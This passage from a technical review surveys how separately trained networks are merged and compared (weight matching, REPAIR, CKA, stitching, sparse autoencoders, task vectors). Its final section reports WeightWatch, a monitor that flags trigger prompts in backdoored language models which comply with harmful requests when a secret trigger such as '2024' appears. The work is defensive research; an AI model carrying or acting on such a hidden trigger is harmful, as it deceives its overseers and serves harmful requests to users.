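| ResNet-20 with LayerNorm, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide, ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet-18s were 95.5% accurate, so rescaling removed almost the whole gap. On ImageNet, the merged ResNet-50 was still about 20 percentage points less accurate than the originals after rescaling, so fading activations explain only part of that failure.

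The two ResNet-20 designs differ in how they normalise activations. BatchNorm, the usual choice for ResNets, uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit the weaker activations of a merged network. LayerNorm recalculates its averages for each input, so it partly corrects for the weakening. Jordan and colleagues point out that Ainsworth and colleagues' ResNets used LayerNorm. They think this explains why those networks merged without a barrier, while Singh and Jaggi's standard ResNets, aligned by optimal transport, did not. So whether a merge failed depended on a design choice that has little to do with which features the networks learned.

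Lubana and colleagues found a barrier after activation matching between a ResNet-18 trained on images with boxes and one trained on images without them. But two ResNet-18s trained on the same ordinary images can also have a large barrier after matching. To attribute the barrier to the boxes, we would need to know how much higher it is than the barrier between two networks that were both trained without them.

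Qu and Horváth trace the fading to an imbalance between signals and biases. They split a layer's activations into the signal, f(x) − f(0), which depends on the input, and f(0), which doesn't. Averaging tends to shrink the weights, so the signal shrinks in every layer, while a bias shrinks only in the layers after it is added. If each layer reduces what it receives to 80%, the signal falls to 11% of its original size after ten layers, but a bias added in the ninth layer falls only to 80%. The biases can then dominate the output, making it nearly the same for every input.

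REPAIR can make this worse by restoring the original networks' average activations, which include the biases' contribution. Two VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10 each had an accuracy just under 92%, and merging them with activation matching gave a network with 46.5% accuracy. REPAIR lowered this to 39.1%, but rescaling without restoring the averages instead raised it to 84.7%. All three merges used the same original networks and alignment. REPAIR still worked best for networks with skip connections and on ImageNet.

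Qu and Horváth found the same fading of activations after pruning a single network (deleting many of its weights at once). Rescaling the activations improved the pruned networks considerably. Pruning involves no second network, so disagreement between two sets of features can't be the cause of the fading there.

### Merging networks for several tasks

Merging also works less well as more tasks are merged. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, trained two VGG-16s separately on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of both for up to 12 tasks, including recognising plants, satellite images and tissue samples. Non-local merging is their term for merging copies of different checkpoints. They aligned the two checkpoints by weight matching, reordered the fine-tuned copies in the same way, and added up the task vectors.

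The merged networks did much worse than merges of copies from one checkpoint. Their activations had the wrong scale, so for each task Sharma and colleagues rescaled them to match those of the network fine-tuned for it. The table shows the merged network's accuracy as a percentage of the fine-tuned networks' accuracy, averaged over tasks.

| Networks merged | 4 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
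| One checkpoint | 73.0% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| Two checkpoints, aligned | 45.8% | 36.2% | 30.2% |
| One checkpoint, rescaled | 91.0% | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Two checkpoints, aligned and rescaled | 85.9% | 81.3% | 70.2% |

Merging the two checkpoints lowered performance by about 25 percentage points before rescaling and by 3 to 7 points after it, so most of the apparent incompatibility was a problem of scale. To apply the correction, however, the user has to know which task each input belongs to. A single correction for all tasks helped with four tasks, but performance fell sharply as more were added.

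Merging can also fail badly when the networks come from the same checkpoint. Sharma and colleagues merged Vision Transformers fine-tuned for 12 tasks. The merged network kept 89% of the accuracy when the checkpoint had been trained on 14 million images, but only 33% when it had been trained on 1.2 million. Fine-tuning moved copies of the weaker checkpoint further from their starting point, often across a barrier, which increased interference between tasks.

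There may also be a limit on how many networks fit into one set of weights. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) proves that the limited effective parameter space restricts how many models can be merged successfully, and that each added model brings a smaller benefit. A merge of 12 networks could therefore fail even if every pair merged well.

### When the weights can't express a good alignment

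Even a good match between two networks' activations may be impossible to build into one set of weights. *Debugging ReBasin* compared weight merges with run-time merges, which combine the two networks' aligned activations directly, and traced most of the damage from merging narrow ResNets to this kind of problem.

The obstacle was the residual stream, because every block within a stage (a group of layers of the same width) adds its output to the same channels. Suppose channel A1 matches B1 best after the first block but B2 after the third. A run-time merge can use a different matching at each position, but a weight merge needs one matching for the whole stage. Some positions will therefore be matched poorly, even if good matches exist at every position.

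In narrow networks, trained maps between the two networks' activations worked better than maps calculated from a formula, but this advantage disappeared as the networks got wider. So even a failed run-time merge might be due to a poor choice of map.

A merge can also fail misleadingly because the search was limited to reorderings. Lubana and colleagues thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter much for networks trained with SGD. But when Theus and colleagues merged small Vision Transformers, reordering alone left a barrier, and rotating the residual stream removed it. Someone who had tried only reorderings might have concluded that these networks used different mechanisms.

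### When a failure is informative

A failed merge is informative when a comparable pair merges successfully under the same procedure. Juneja and colleagues had such a comparison, because models with the same strategy merged well with each other. For independently trained networks, a good test would be to train several with a cue and several without it, then compare the barriers within each group to those between the groups. All pairs should have the same architecture, alignment method and rescaling. If only the pairs from different groups fail to merge, the cue is a likely cause.

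The alignment method should also be able to realign shuffled copies of one network, a test that Entezari and colleagues' search failed on deep networks. If the method passes and the merge still fails after rescaling, averaging the aligned activations at run time can show whether the weights are the obstacle. If averaging the activations works but merging the weights doesn't, that is evidence that the networks' representations are compatible.

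If the run-time merge also fails, the networks more plausibly learned different features, but it is better to measure directly how well their features match. The correlation between aligned units measures this better than the merged network's accuracy, which rescaling alone can change greatly.

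## What other measures of similarity say

A merge tests for common features only indirectly, through the accuracy of the averaged network. Other methods compare the two networks' activations. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used such a method in the first detailed study of whether separately trained networks learn the same features. It also suggested that matching units before averaging weights might make it easier to train one network on several machines, an early version of the idea behind merging by alignment.

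### Matching individual units

Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, all based on an early design called AlexNet. The networks differed only in their starting weights, and each was about 59% accurate. For every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, the researchers computed the correlation between the units' activations. They first matched each unit to its most correlated partner, allowing several units to share a partner, and then required the matching to be one-to-one.

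This method ignores the order of the units and the scale of their activations. It can miss a feature that one network represents with a single unit and the other spreads over several.

Many units had a close counterpart, but fewer did in deeper layers. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

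When the two kinds of matching disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces and the other five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. To test for such groups, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers didn't understand why.

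Li and colleagues concluded that some features recur reliably while others appear in only one network, and that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different units. Horoi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNets when they developed CCA Merge. However, the direct evidence that small groups of units match across networks comes from only the first two layers of one architecture.

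### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. It measures whether inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Both networks process the same inputs, and their activations go into two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of CKA is

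CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, apart from a constant that cancels. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change CKA. In the earlier example, one layer had units a and b, and the other had a + b and a − b. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, no unit in one layer has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. But CKA is 1, because the second layer's activations are a rotated, reflected and enlarged version of the first layer's.

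CKA does change if a linear map stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that if a measure stays the same under every invertible linear map, it gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as inputs, so it can't compare very wide layers.

Another test measured how often CKA could find the corresponding layer in a separately trained network. Across ten image classifiers with ten layers each, the layer with the highest CKA was the right one 99.3% of the time. Measures based on canonical correlation, the technique behind CCA Merge, were right at most 15% of the time.

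CKA can miss a great deal, because it gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. It can be rewritten as

CKA = Σ λᵢᴬ λⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · uⱼᴮ)² / (√Σ(λᵢᴬ)² √Σ(λⱼᴮ)²)

where λ measures how much the activations vary along each of a layer's main directions, and u lists the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. Networks A and C from the discussion of "the same features" show the effect. Both compute x, but only A's hidden layer represents the absolute value of x. For inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, their CKA is still 0.97, because A's activations vary four times as much along the direction for x as along the one for its absolute value.

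Trained networks show a similar pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that two classifiers agreed mainly along the directions in which their activations varied most, in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the layer had units. In the layer before the output, this shared subspace had about 10 dimensions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

This agrees with Ito and colleagues' finding that weight matching mostly aligns strong directions. But the two results aren't fully independent, because weight matching and CKA both give strong directions more weight. We can learn little about weak directions from either method.

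CKA also rose towards 1 as networks got wider, and early layers were similar even between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Untrained networks scored much lower, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the similarity. But a high score still needs to be compared with a baseline, because width and depth inflate CKA, according to a 2026 critique by Gröger and colleagues (discussed in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026). After they corrected for chance, only the agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

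### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed a method that Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015:

1. Take the first few layers of network B and the remaining layers of network A, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a simple layer between them, usually a linear map.
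3. Train only that layer, so that the combined network does A's task as well as possible.

The stitching penalty is the combined network's loss minus A's own loss. It is unaffected by any difference that the inserted layer can undo, or by any direction that A's later layers don't use. For example, adding 1,000 random, useless units to B's layer would lower CKA, but the inserted layer can discard them.

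On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks with different starting weights at every layer, with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. The networks included ResNet-18 at half, standard and double width, and a Vision Transformer. When they used an untrained network for the first layers instead, the extra error was high, especially at later layers. They also stitched a ResNet-18 trained without labels to one trained with them, and the extra error never exceeded 3%, although CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

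One of their experiments resembles the shuffled-label control proposed above for merging. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or all of the labels randomized, then stitched the early layers of these networks into a normal network. Layers from the first half worked as well as the normal network's own when 10% or 50% of the labels were random, but not when all of them were. The compatibility therefore doesn't come from the images and the architecture alone.

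A successful stitch can be misleading, because the inserted layer learns from the labels. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by their shape and another to recognise background colours. They trained the stitch on images in which each digit had its own colour. They could stitch the colour network's early layers into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

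The shape network might have been using traces of shape that the colour network passed on. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits, and a receiving network trained only on greyscale digits. The combined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the first network with random noise grouped into one cluster per class, and successfully stitched this into digit and ImageNet classifiers. An ImageNet network stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier reached 88% accuracy on ten classes of photographs, compared with the birdsong classifier's 78% on its own task.

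Smith and colleagues think the stitches work mainly because the classes already form separate clusters. The inserted layer only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiving network assigns to the right class. When they added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

This explanation applies less well to some of Bansal and colleagues' results. Early layers of an ImageNet classifier don't separate the classes well, and the clustered noise reached only 4 to 5% accuracy when stitched in before either of the first two blocks of layers. Successful stitches at early layers of realistic networks are therefore better evidence of compatible features than those near the output.

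Another option is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's activations instead of the labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this direct matching because stitches trained on the task can produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally has. Task-trained stitches can even make some other layers look more similar to a layer than the layer itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching is too strict because it also penalises differences that don't affect later layers. It proposes training the stitch so that the later layers' activations match those of the unmodified network.

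*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, bounds the error after stitching. High alignment can therefore guarantee a good stitch, but the experiments with noise show that networks can also stitch well without it.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers also compare features extracted with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a candidate feature. To compare two dictionaries, researchers match their entries one to one, often with the Hungarian algorithm, which merging also uses, and count the pairs that point in nearly the same direction.

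The comparison ignores the order of the entries, but the result also depends on the autoencoders' training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its matched directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard in Pythia-160M, and 30% did in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

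If dictionaries for the same network agree on only 30% of features, then two networks whose dictionaries agree on 30% could still have identical features. Directions in separately trained networks also have different coordinates, so researchers must either align the networks first or compare when the features are active.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that don't recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller. Smaller dictionaries also increased the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

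Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. They rarely recurred individually across runs, but the subspace they spanned together did recur. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this to different autoencoders learning different directions within that subspace.

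Li and colleagues had described the same pattern for units in separate networks. But here all the autoencoders were trained on the same network, so the differences between their directions can't reflect differences in what the network learned. Some failures to match features across networks may also not reflect differences in what the networks learned.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

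In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader form of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as models grow, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs models represent as similar, so the hypothesis doesn't require models to have matching units or even the same list of features.

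Zhou, Salhan and colleagues tested a version of this with language models trained on one language each. They mainly compared 36 pairs of small models for nine languages, which have the same architecture but separate weights, vocabularies and training texts. The average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for sentences and their translations, and 0.17 for sentences paired at random. Five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups gave similar results (0.71 and 0.18). CKA was higher for models trained on more data and for closely related languages.

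They then fitted a rotation between each pair of models on several thousand translated sentences. For new sentences, the rotated representation was closest to that of the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation. More flexible maps came closer to the exact activations, but their output was closest to the correct translation less often (about 81% of the time).

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues' strongest test used the same rotations to transfer facts. While another model was processing a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its representation of the country with the English model's rotated representation of a different country. This raised the probability of the second country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Using the model's own representation of the second country succeeded in 76 to 98% of cases, and using random activations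 succeeded in about half. They fitted the rotations on whole sentences and never adjusted them for this task, so clustering by class can't explain the result in the way it explains Smith and colleagues' stitches. But the test covers only a few types of fact, and a higher probability doesn't always change the model's answer.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared representations by their effect on a model's output. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used CKA to compare the arrangement of these directions across 23 language models from five families. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in late ones. The models' output weights alone, which also assign each word a direction, gave 0.64, so much of the agreement exists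 before the intermediate layers are taken into account.

A rotation fitted on some words also mapped directions for other words from one language model to another. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations steered its output 92% as well as directions from the best unrestricted linear map. The same approach worked between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text. A rotated direction for an object raised the classifier's score for that object above almost all others.

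These results are strong evidence that the networks share subspaces with a similar internal arrangement. As with rotations of the residual stream, they don't show which directions in those subspaces are features.

### Networks that learn different things

Convergence is also far from complete. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models and counted the images that only one model in a pair classified correctly. This number was lowest for networks that differed only in their starting weights, higher when the settings or architecture differed, and highest when the training objective or dataset differed.

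To compare features directly, researchers combined part of a ResNet-50's final representation with part of another model's, keeping the total no larger than the ResNet-50's full representation. A simple classifier trained on half of each did better than one trained on all of either. The gain was largest when the other model was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The models therefore have overlapping features, but each also represents something useful that the other lacks or represents in a form that is harder to use.

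CKA could easily understate differences between two networks' features if those differences lie in directions with little variance. Stitching could miss them too, because a later layer that never learned to use a feature isn't affected by its absence. The features these measures miss may matter more for robustness than the common ones, since two models can agree on most images and still fail on different ones.

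### Averaging similarities instead of weights

CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs, and models can be merged by averaging those tables. In *Model Merging via Averaged Representational Similarity*, Wang, Subramaniam and colleagues do this for models trained separately on different, unbalanced datasets. For each model, they compute a kernel, which contains the dot product between the model's representations of every pair of inputs, and they average the kernels. They then train a new "student" network so that each input has the same nearest neighbours as in the averaged kernel. This consistently improved performance.

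The units don't need to be aligned, because a kernel doesn't depend on their order. Networks A and B from the first section have the same two hidden units in opposite orders. For inputs 3 and −3, A's activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3), while B's are (0, 3) and (3, 0). Both kernels have 9 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so averaging them gives the same kernel. Averaging the weights instead gives a network that always outputs 0.

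Kernels for the same inputs can always be averaged, whatever the networks learned, so being able to average them isn't evidence of common features. The average kernel also became more like that of a more accurate model, which is more informative because it suggests that the models' errors partly cancelled while their shared structure remained. The method also trains a new network, so it isn't merging as defined here.

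### Where merging and the other measures disagree

Direct comparisons and merging both show more similarity in wider networks than in narrower ones, and in trained networks than in untrained ones. Both also give more evidence for common subspaces than for matching units. They disagree mostly because of differences in what each method allows.

| Method | Map between the networks | What determines the map | Layers that must fit at once |
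|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Reordering | Activations | One |
| CKA | None needed | Not applicable | One |
| Stitching | Usually linear | Usually the labels | One |
| Merging after weight matching | Reordering | Weights | All |

The language models that Zhou, Salhan and colleagues studied are an example of the last column. They used rotations that transferred facts well, but fitted a separate rotation for each layer, which a merge can't do. This may help explain why language models look so similar under CKA although the best known alignment still leaves a loss barrier between even small ones.

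For image classifiers, some of the disagreement between stitching and merging comes only from the scale of activations. Bansal and colleagues could stitch ResNet-18s at every layer, while Jordan and colleagues' aligned ResNet-18s merged well only after REPAIR, which corrects that scale. Bansal and colleagues' stitching layers included normalisation, which corrects it in much the same way.

The opposite disagreement is also possible, because very wide networks can merge whether or not they share features. CKA can help show whether they do, because it ignores which units carry a feature. When two networks' features are in different units, their CKA is 1 if the features are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

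Merging provides information that CKA and linear stitching leave out, because it depends on which inputs activate each unit. A layer with units a and b and a layer with units a + b and a − b have a CKA of 1, but ReLU sets their units to zero on different inputs, so no reordering of the units makes the layers' weights average well. When a merge works because the two networks' computations line up, matched units in every layer must be active on mostly the same inputs.

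## What merging offers interpretability research

To merge two networks without damage, an algorithm has to select which parts to combine and which to keep apart. Khan and colleagues argue that these selections are useful for interpretability because they link specific units and weights to specific tasks. That is true only if the algorithm combines parts that do the same job. A working merge doesn't show this, because a merge can also work by keeping two computations separate. Each proposed use therefore also needs an intervention that shows what the supposedly common parts do.

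### Partial merging as a search for common units

Reordering gives each unit a partner in the other network, however poor the match. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, relaxed this rule by letting two units of the same network merge with each other. In each layer, ZipIt! works as follows:

1. Run both networks on a sample of unlabelled images, and compute the correlation between the activations of every pair of units, both within and across the networks.
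2. Merge the most correlated pair into one unit, whose activation is the average of the two.
3. Repeat with the remaining units until each has a partner, so that two layers of n units become one layer of n units.
4. Adjust the next layer's weights so that each network reads the merged unit wherever it used to read one of the originals.

Suppose networks A and B each have two units in a layer. A1 and A2 have a correlation of 0.9, B1 and B2 have a correlation of 0.7, and the highest correlation between the networks is 0.4. ZipIt! merges A1 with A2 and B1 with B2, so each unit in the new layer combines units from only one network. If the correlations within the networks were 0.2, ZipIt! would merge units across the networks, even though A's units would be no more similar to B's than before.

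Stoica and colleagues tested pairs of networks that had different starting weights and were trained on different classes. The table shows accuracy across both networks' classes.

| Networks and dataset | Ensemble | Reordering by activations | ZipIt!, all layers | ZipIt!, early layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 58.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 73.5% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 70.2% |
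| ResNet-50, ImageNet (400 classes) | 63.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 60.9% |

ZipIt! has a setting that limits the share of merges within a single network. For CIFAR-100, the best limit was above 80%. On ImageNet the limit made no difference, and ZipIt! merged mostly across the two networks. The share of merges across networks may therefore be a poor measure of common features. By that measure, the ImageNet networks would seem to have more in common than the CIFAR-100 ones, yet merging all their layers produced a network that barely worked.

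Stoica and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The wide CIFAR-100 networks have units that duplicate others, while the ImageNet networks have few. They also prove that merging the random two-layer networks in Entezari and colleagues' theorem need not raise the loss if at least half the units are redundant. Each network then fits into half of the layer, whatever its features are. The share of merges across networks therefore depends on spare capacity as well as on common features.

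The correlations are more informative. In the CIFAR-100 pairs, the average correlation between the two networks fell from 0.50 at layer 7 to 0.37 at layer 13 and 0.27 at layer 19. Accuracy also rose when the later layers stayed separate, as in the last column of the table. Both results suggest that the two networks have more in common in their early layers than in their later ones, which agrees with direct comparisons of activations. But accuracy may also have risen because leaving layers unmerged makes the network larger. Merging 13 of the 20 layers produced a network that uses a third more computation than one of the originals.

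The training method also made the CIFAR networks easier to merge. Stoica and colleagues trained them to match numerical encodings of the class names, so both networks produced outputs in the same space. With ordinary class labels, merging all the layers of two even wider ResNet-20s gave 27.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Each original network scored about 37% on its own, despite having seen only half the classes.

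### Keeping dissimilar units apart

*PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) lets the merged network grow so that dissimilar units can stay separate. It first pairs the two networks' units by activation matching. In a layer of d units, it then merges the k pairs whose activations differ least and keeps both units of every other pair, which leaves 2d − k units. For example, a layer of 512 units with 400 merged pairs becomes a layer of 624. Finally, it refits the merged weights so that each layer turns the average of the two networks' aligned activations into the corresponding average for the next layer.

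To choose how many pairs to merge in each layer, Nasery and colleagues measure accuracy when they merge only that layer and when they merge every layer except that one. They use these measurements to estimate which combination will be most accurate for a given total size. This worked better than merging the same share in every layer.

Keeping even a few units separate made merged networks much more accurate. Nasery and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different starting weights, fine-tuned them on different styles of image, such as clip art and photographs, and merged them in pairs. Without the refitting step, average accuracy was about 16% when the merged network was the size of one original and about 46% when it was 20% larger. An ensemble, which is twice the size of one original, reached 57%. If the share of merged units were the same in every layer, a 20% increase in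 size would mean merging about 90% of the units.

The share of units that PLeaS merges depends on the size the user chooses for the merged network and on how PLeaS measures similarity. Two units that are almost always inactive have nearly identical activations, so PLeaS merges them first. Merging 90% of the units therefore does not show that 90% are common to both networks and 10% belong to only one.

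The earlier example of two networks with four hidden units each shows the problem. A uses only units 1 and 2, and B uses only units 3 and 4. Activation matching pairs A's active units with B's active units, and the idle units with each other. If we merge half of the pairs, PLeaS merges the idle ones, because they don't differ, and keeps all four active units. The new layer has six units and preserves both computations, but the merged units carry no features. In very wide networks, where most units are idle, PLeaS could merge the great majority of units even if the networks had no features in common.

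Partial merging can therefore suggest candidates for common units, but it can't confirm them. To check a candidate, researchers can run network A and replace the unit's activation with its partner's activation on the same image, adjusted for scale. If the two units have the same function, A's output should hardly change, and it should change much more when the replacement comes from an equally active unit that isn't the partner. Researchers should also confirm that silencing the unit changes A's output, because if it doesn't, any replacement that stays near zero will appear to work.

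### Following features into a merged model

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) looked for each parent model's features in the merged model, rather than inferring common features from a successful merge. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on simple children's stories. They merged the copies with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The merged model was about 20% less accurate than each parent on that parent's own material, but about 20% more accurate than the base model.

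Horn and Elliott trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the four models. They ran the models on 3 million tokens and counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of some feature in the next model. By this standard, only 959 of the base model's features persisted into either fine-tuned model. They could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features (7%) to a parent. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning.

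One persistent feature responds to variable assignments, such as the equals sign in a line of code. Horn and Elliott found a version of it in all four models, including the one fine-tuned on stories, with an average correlation of 0.85 between versions. A feature for Python's exception handling disappeared during fine-tuning on Lua. Its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of only 0.41 and responded to many other tokens. Of the features that persisted from the base model through the Lua model to the merged model, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked indentation and line breaks.

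The low rate of persistence probably overstates how much the models changed. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same layer can share fewer than half their features. Horn and Elliott also trained each autoencoder on the data its own model had seen, so the autoencoders' training data differed. A useful baseline would be the number of features shared by two autoencoders that were both trained on the merged model.

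This use of merging doesn't require the parents to share features. If a merged model held two separate computations, the method could still trace each feature to the parent that supplied it. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so the method can detect a feature even when averaging has halved its strength.

A causal test is still needed, because a feature that is active at the right moments may have no effect on what the merged model predicts. Researchers could remove the assignment feature from the activations of both the parent and the merged model, then compare the effect on each model's predictions after an equals sign. If only the parent's predictions change, the merged model has kept the feature but no longer uses it.

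### What a merged model encodes and what it does

A larger study suggests that this gap matters. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) used five methods to merge the instruction-following version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with versions adapted to mathematics or code. They measured behaviour with benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge. They examined the models' internals by training linear classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic properties from the last layer's activations. The probes covered more than 160 tasks, including word structure and syntax.

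The merged models mostly scored between their two parents on the benchmarks. But the probes often found more information about word structure and syntax in the merged models than in either parent, especially for merges with the mathematics model. Probe results correlated only weakly with benchmark results, at 0.14 to 0.33 even for word structure and syntax, where the correlation was strongest. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten merged models (two pairs of parents, each merged with five methods), all from one family.

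Sigrist and Waldis suggest that merging combines complementary knowledge from the two parent models. This is plausible, but it doesn't require the parents to represent syntax in the same way. If each parent encoded different properties well, a merged model that kept both sets in separate directions would also score higher than either parent. The probes can't distinguish this from a merge that aligns common features and makes them clearer.

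A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it affects the model's behaviour. The missing experiment is to remove the direction a probe relies on and see whether the model makes more grammatical errors. Doing this in the merged model and both parents would show whether merging added knowledge that the model uses.

### Task vectors as handles on behaviour

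Task vectors, the weight changes from fine-tuning on a task, start from behaviour instead of individual units. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) gives the formula for adding a task vector τ to a model with weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ sets the strength. To combine several tasks, we add their vectors, each with its own λ.

Task vectors also allow analogies. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, in which an unseen task T is to task A as task B is to task C:

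τ_T = τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C)

Suppose we want a model that writes informal French but have no informal French text. We could take the vector for formal French, add the vector for informal English, and subtract the vector for formal English. This works only if going from formal to informal changes the weights in roughly the same way in both languages.

Adding a task vector is an intervention, so its effect on behaviour is causal, which is an advantage over probes. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues controlled writing style by extracting the weight differences between models trained on contrasting styles and adding them to a base model at an adjustable strength.

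But a task vector contains one number for every weight in the model, so it can show that a certain change produces a certain behaviour without showing which features are involved. Its effect also isn't a simple sum of small changes, because ordinary task arithmetic depends partly on the nonlinear part of the network. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned image models with linear approximations around the checkpoint and added their task vectors. Accuracy dropped significantly, although the linear versions were better at removing a task.

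The success of task addition is weak evidence about whether networks learn the same features. Song and Zheng note that it assumes the task vectors lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so that one task's changes don't disturb another's. Adding two vectors should therefore work best when the tasks change different things. This resembles the separate computations described earlier, except that all the models inherit most of their features from one checkpoint.

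Task vectors remain useful for changing a model's behaviour even if merges often keep computations separate. To explain a behaviour with a task vector, a researcher would have to find a small part of the vector that produces the behaviour on its own, then show that removing only that part eliminates the behaviour and leaves other abilities unchanged.

### Monitoring a model through its weight changes

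In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) break weight changes into interpretable parts. Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with its base model using the difference ΔW between their weight matrices, and involves no merging. For an activation a, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's by ΔW·a, so the strongest output directions of ΔW show where fine-tuning can change the output most.

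The method has four steps:

1. In every layer, compute ΔW for the matrix that produces the attention output and for the one that produces the feed-forward output.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new input for which a cosine falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

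False alarms become rarer as the model processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has at most about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

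Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on language models with backdoors, which make the models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93 to 100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, flagging 36 to 95% of responses about that topic.

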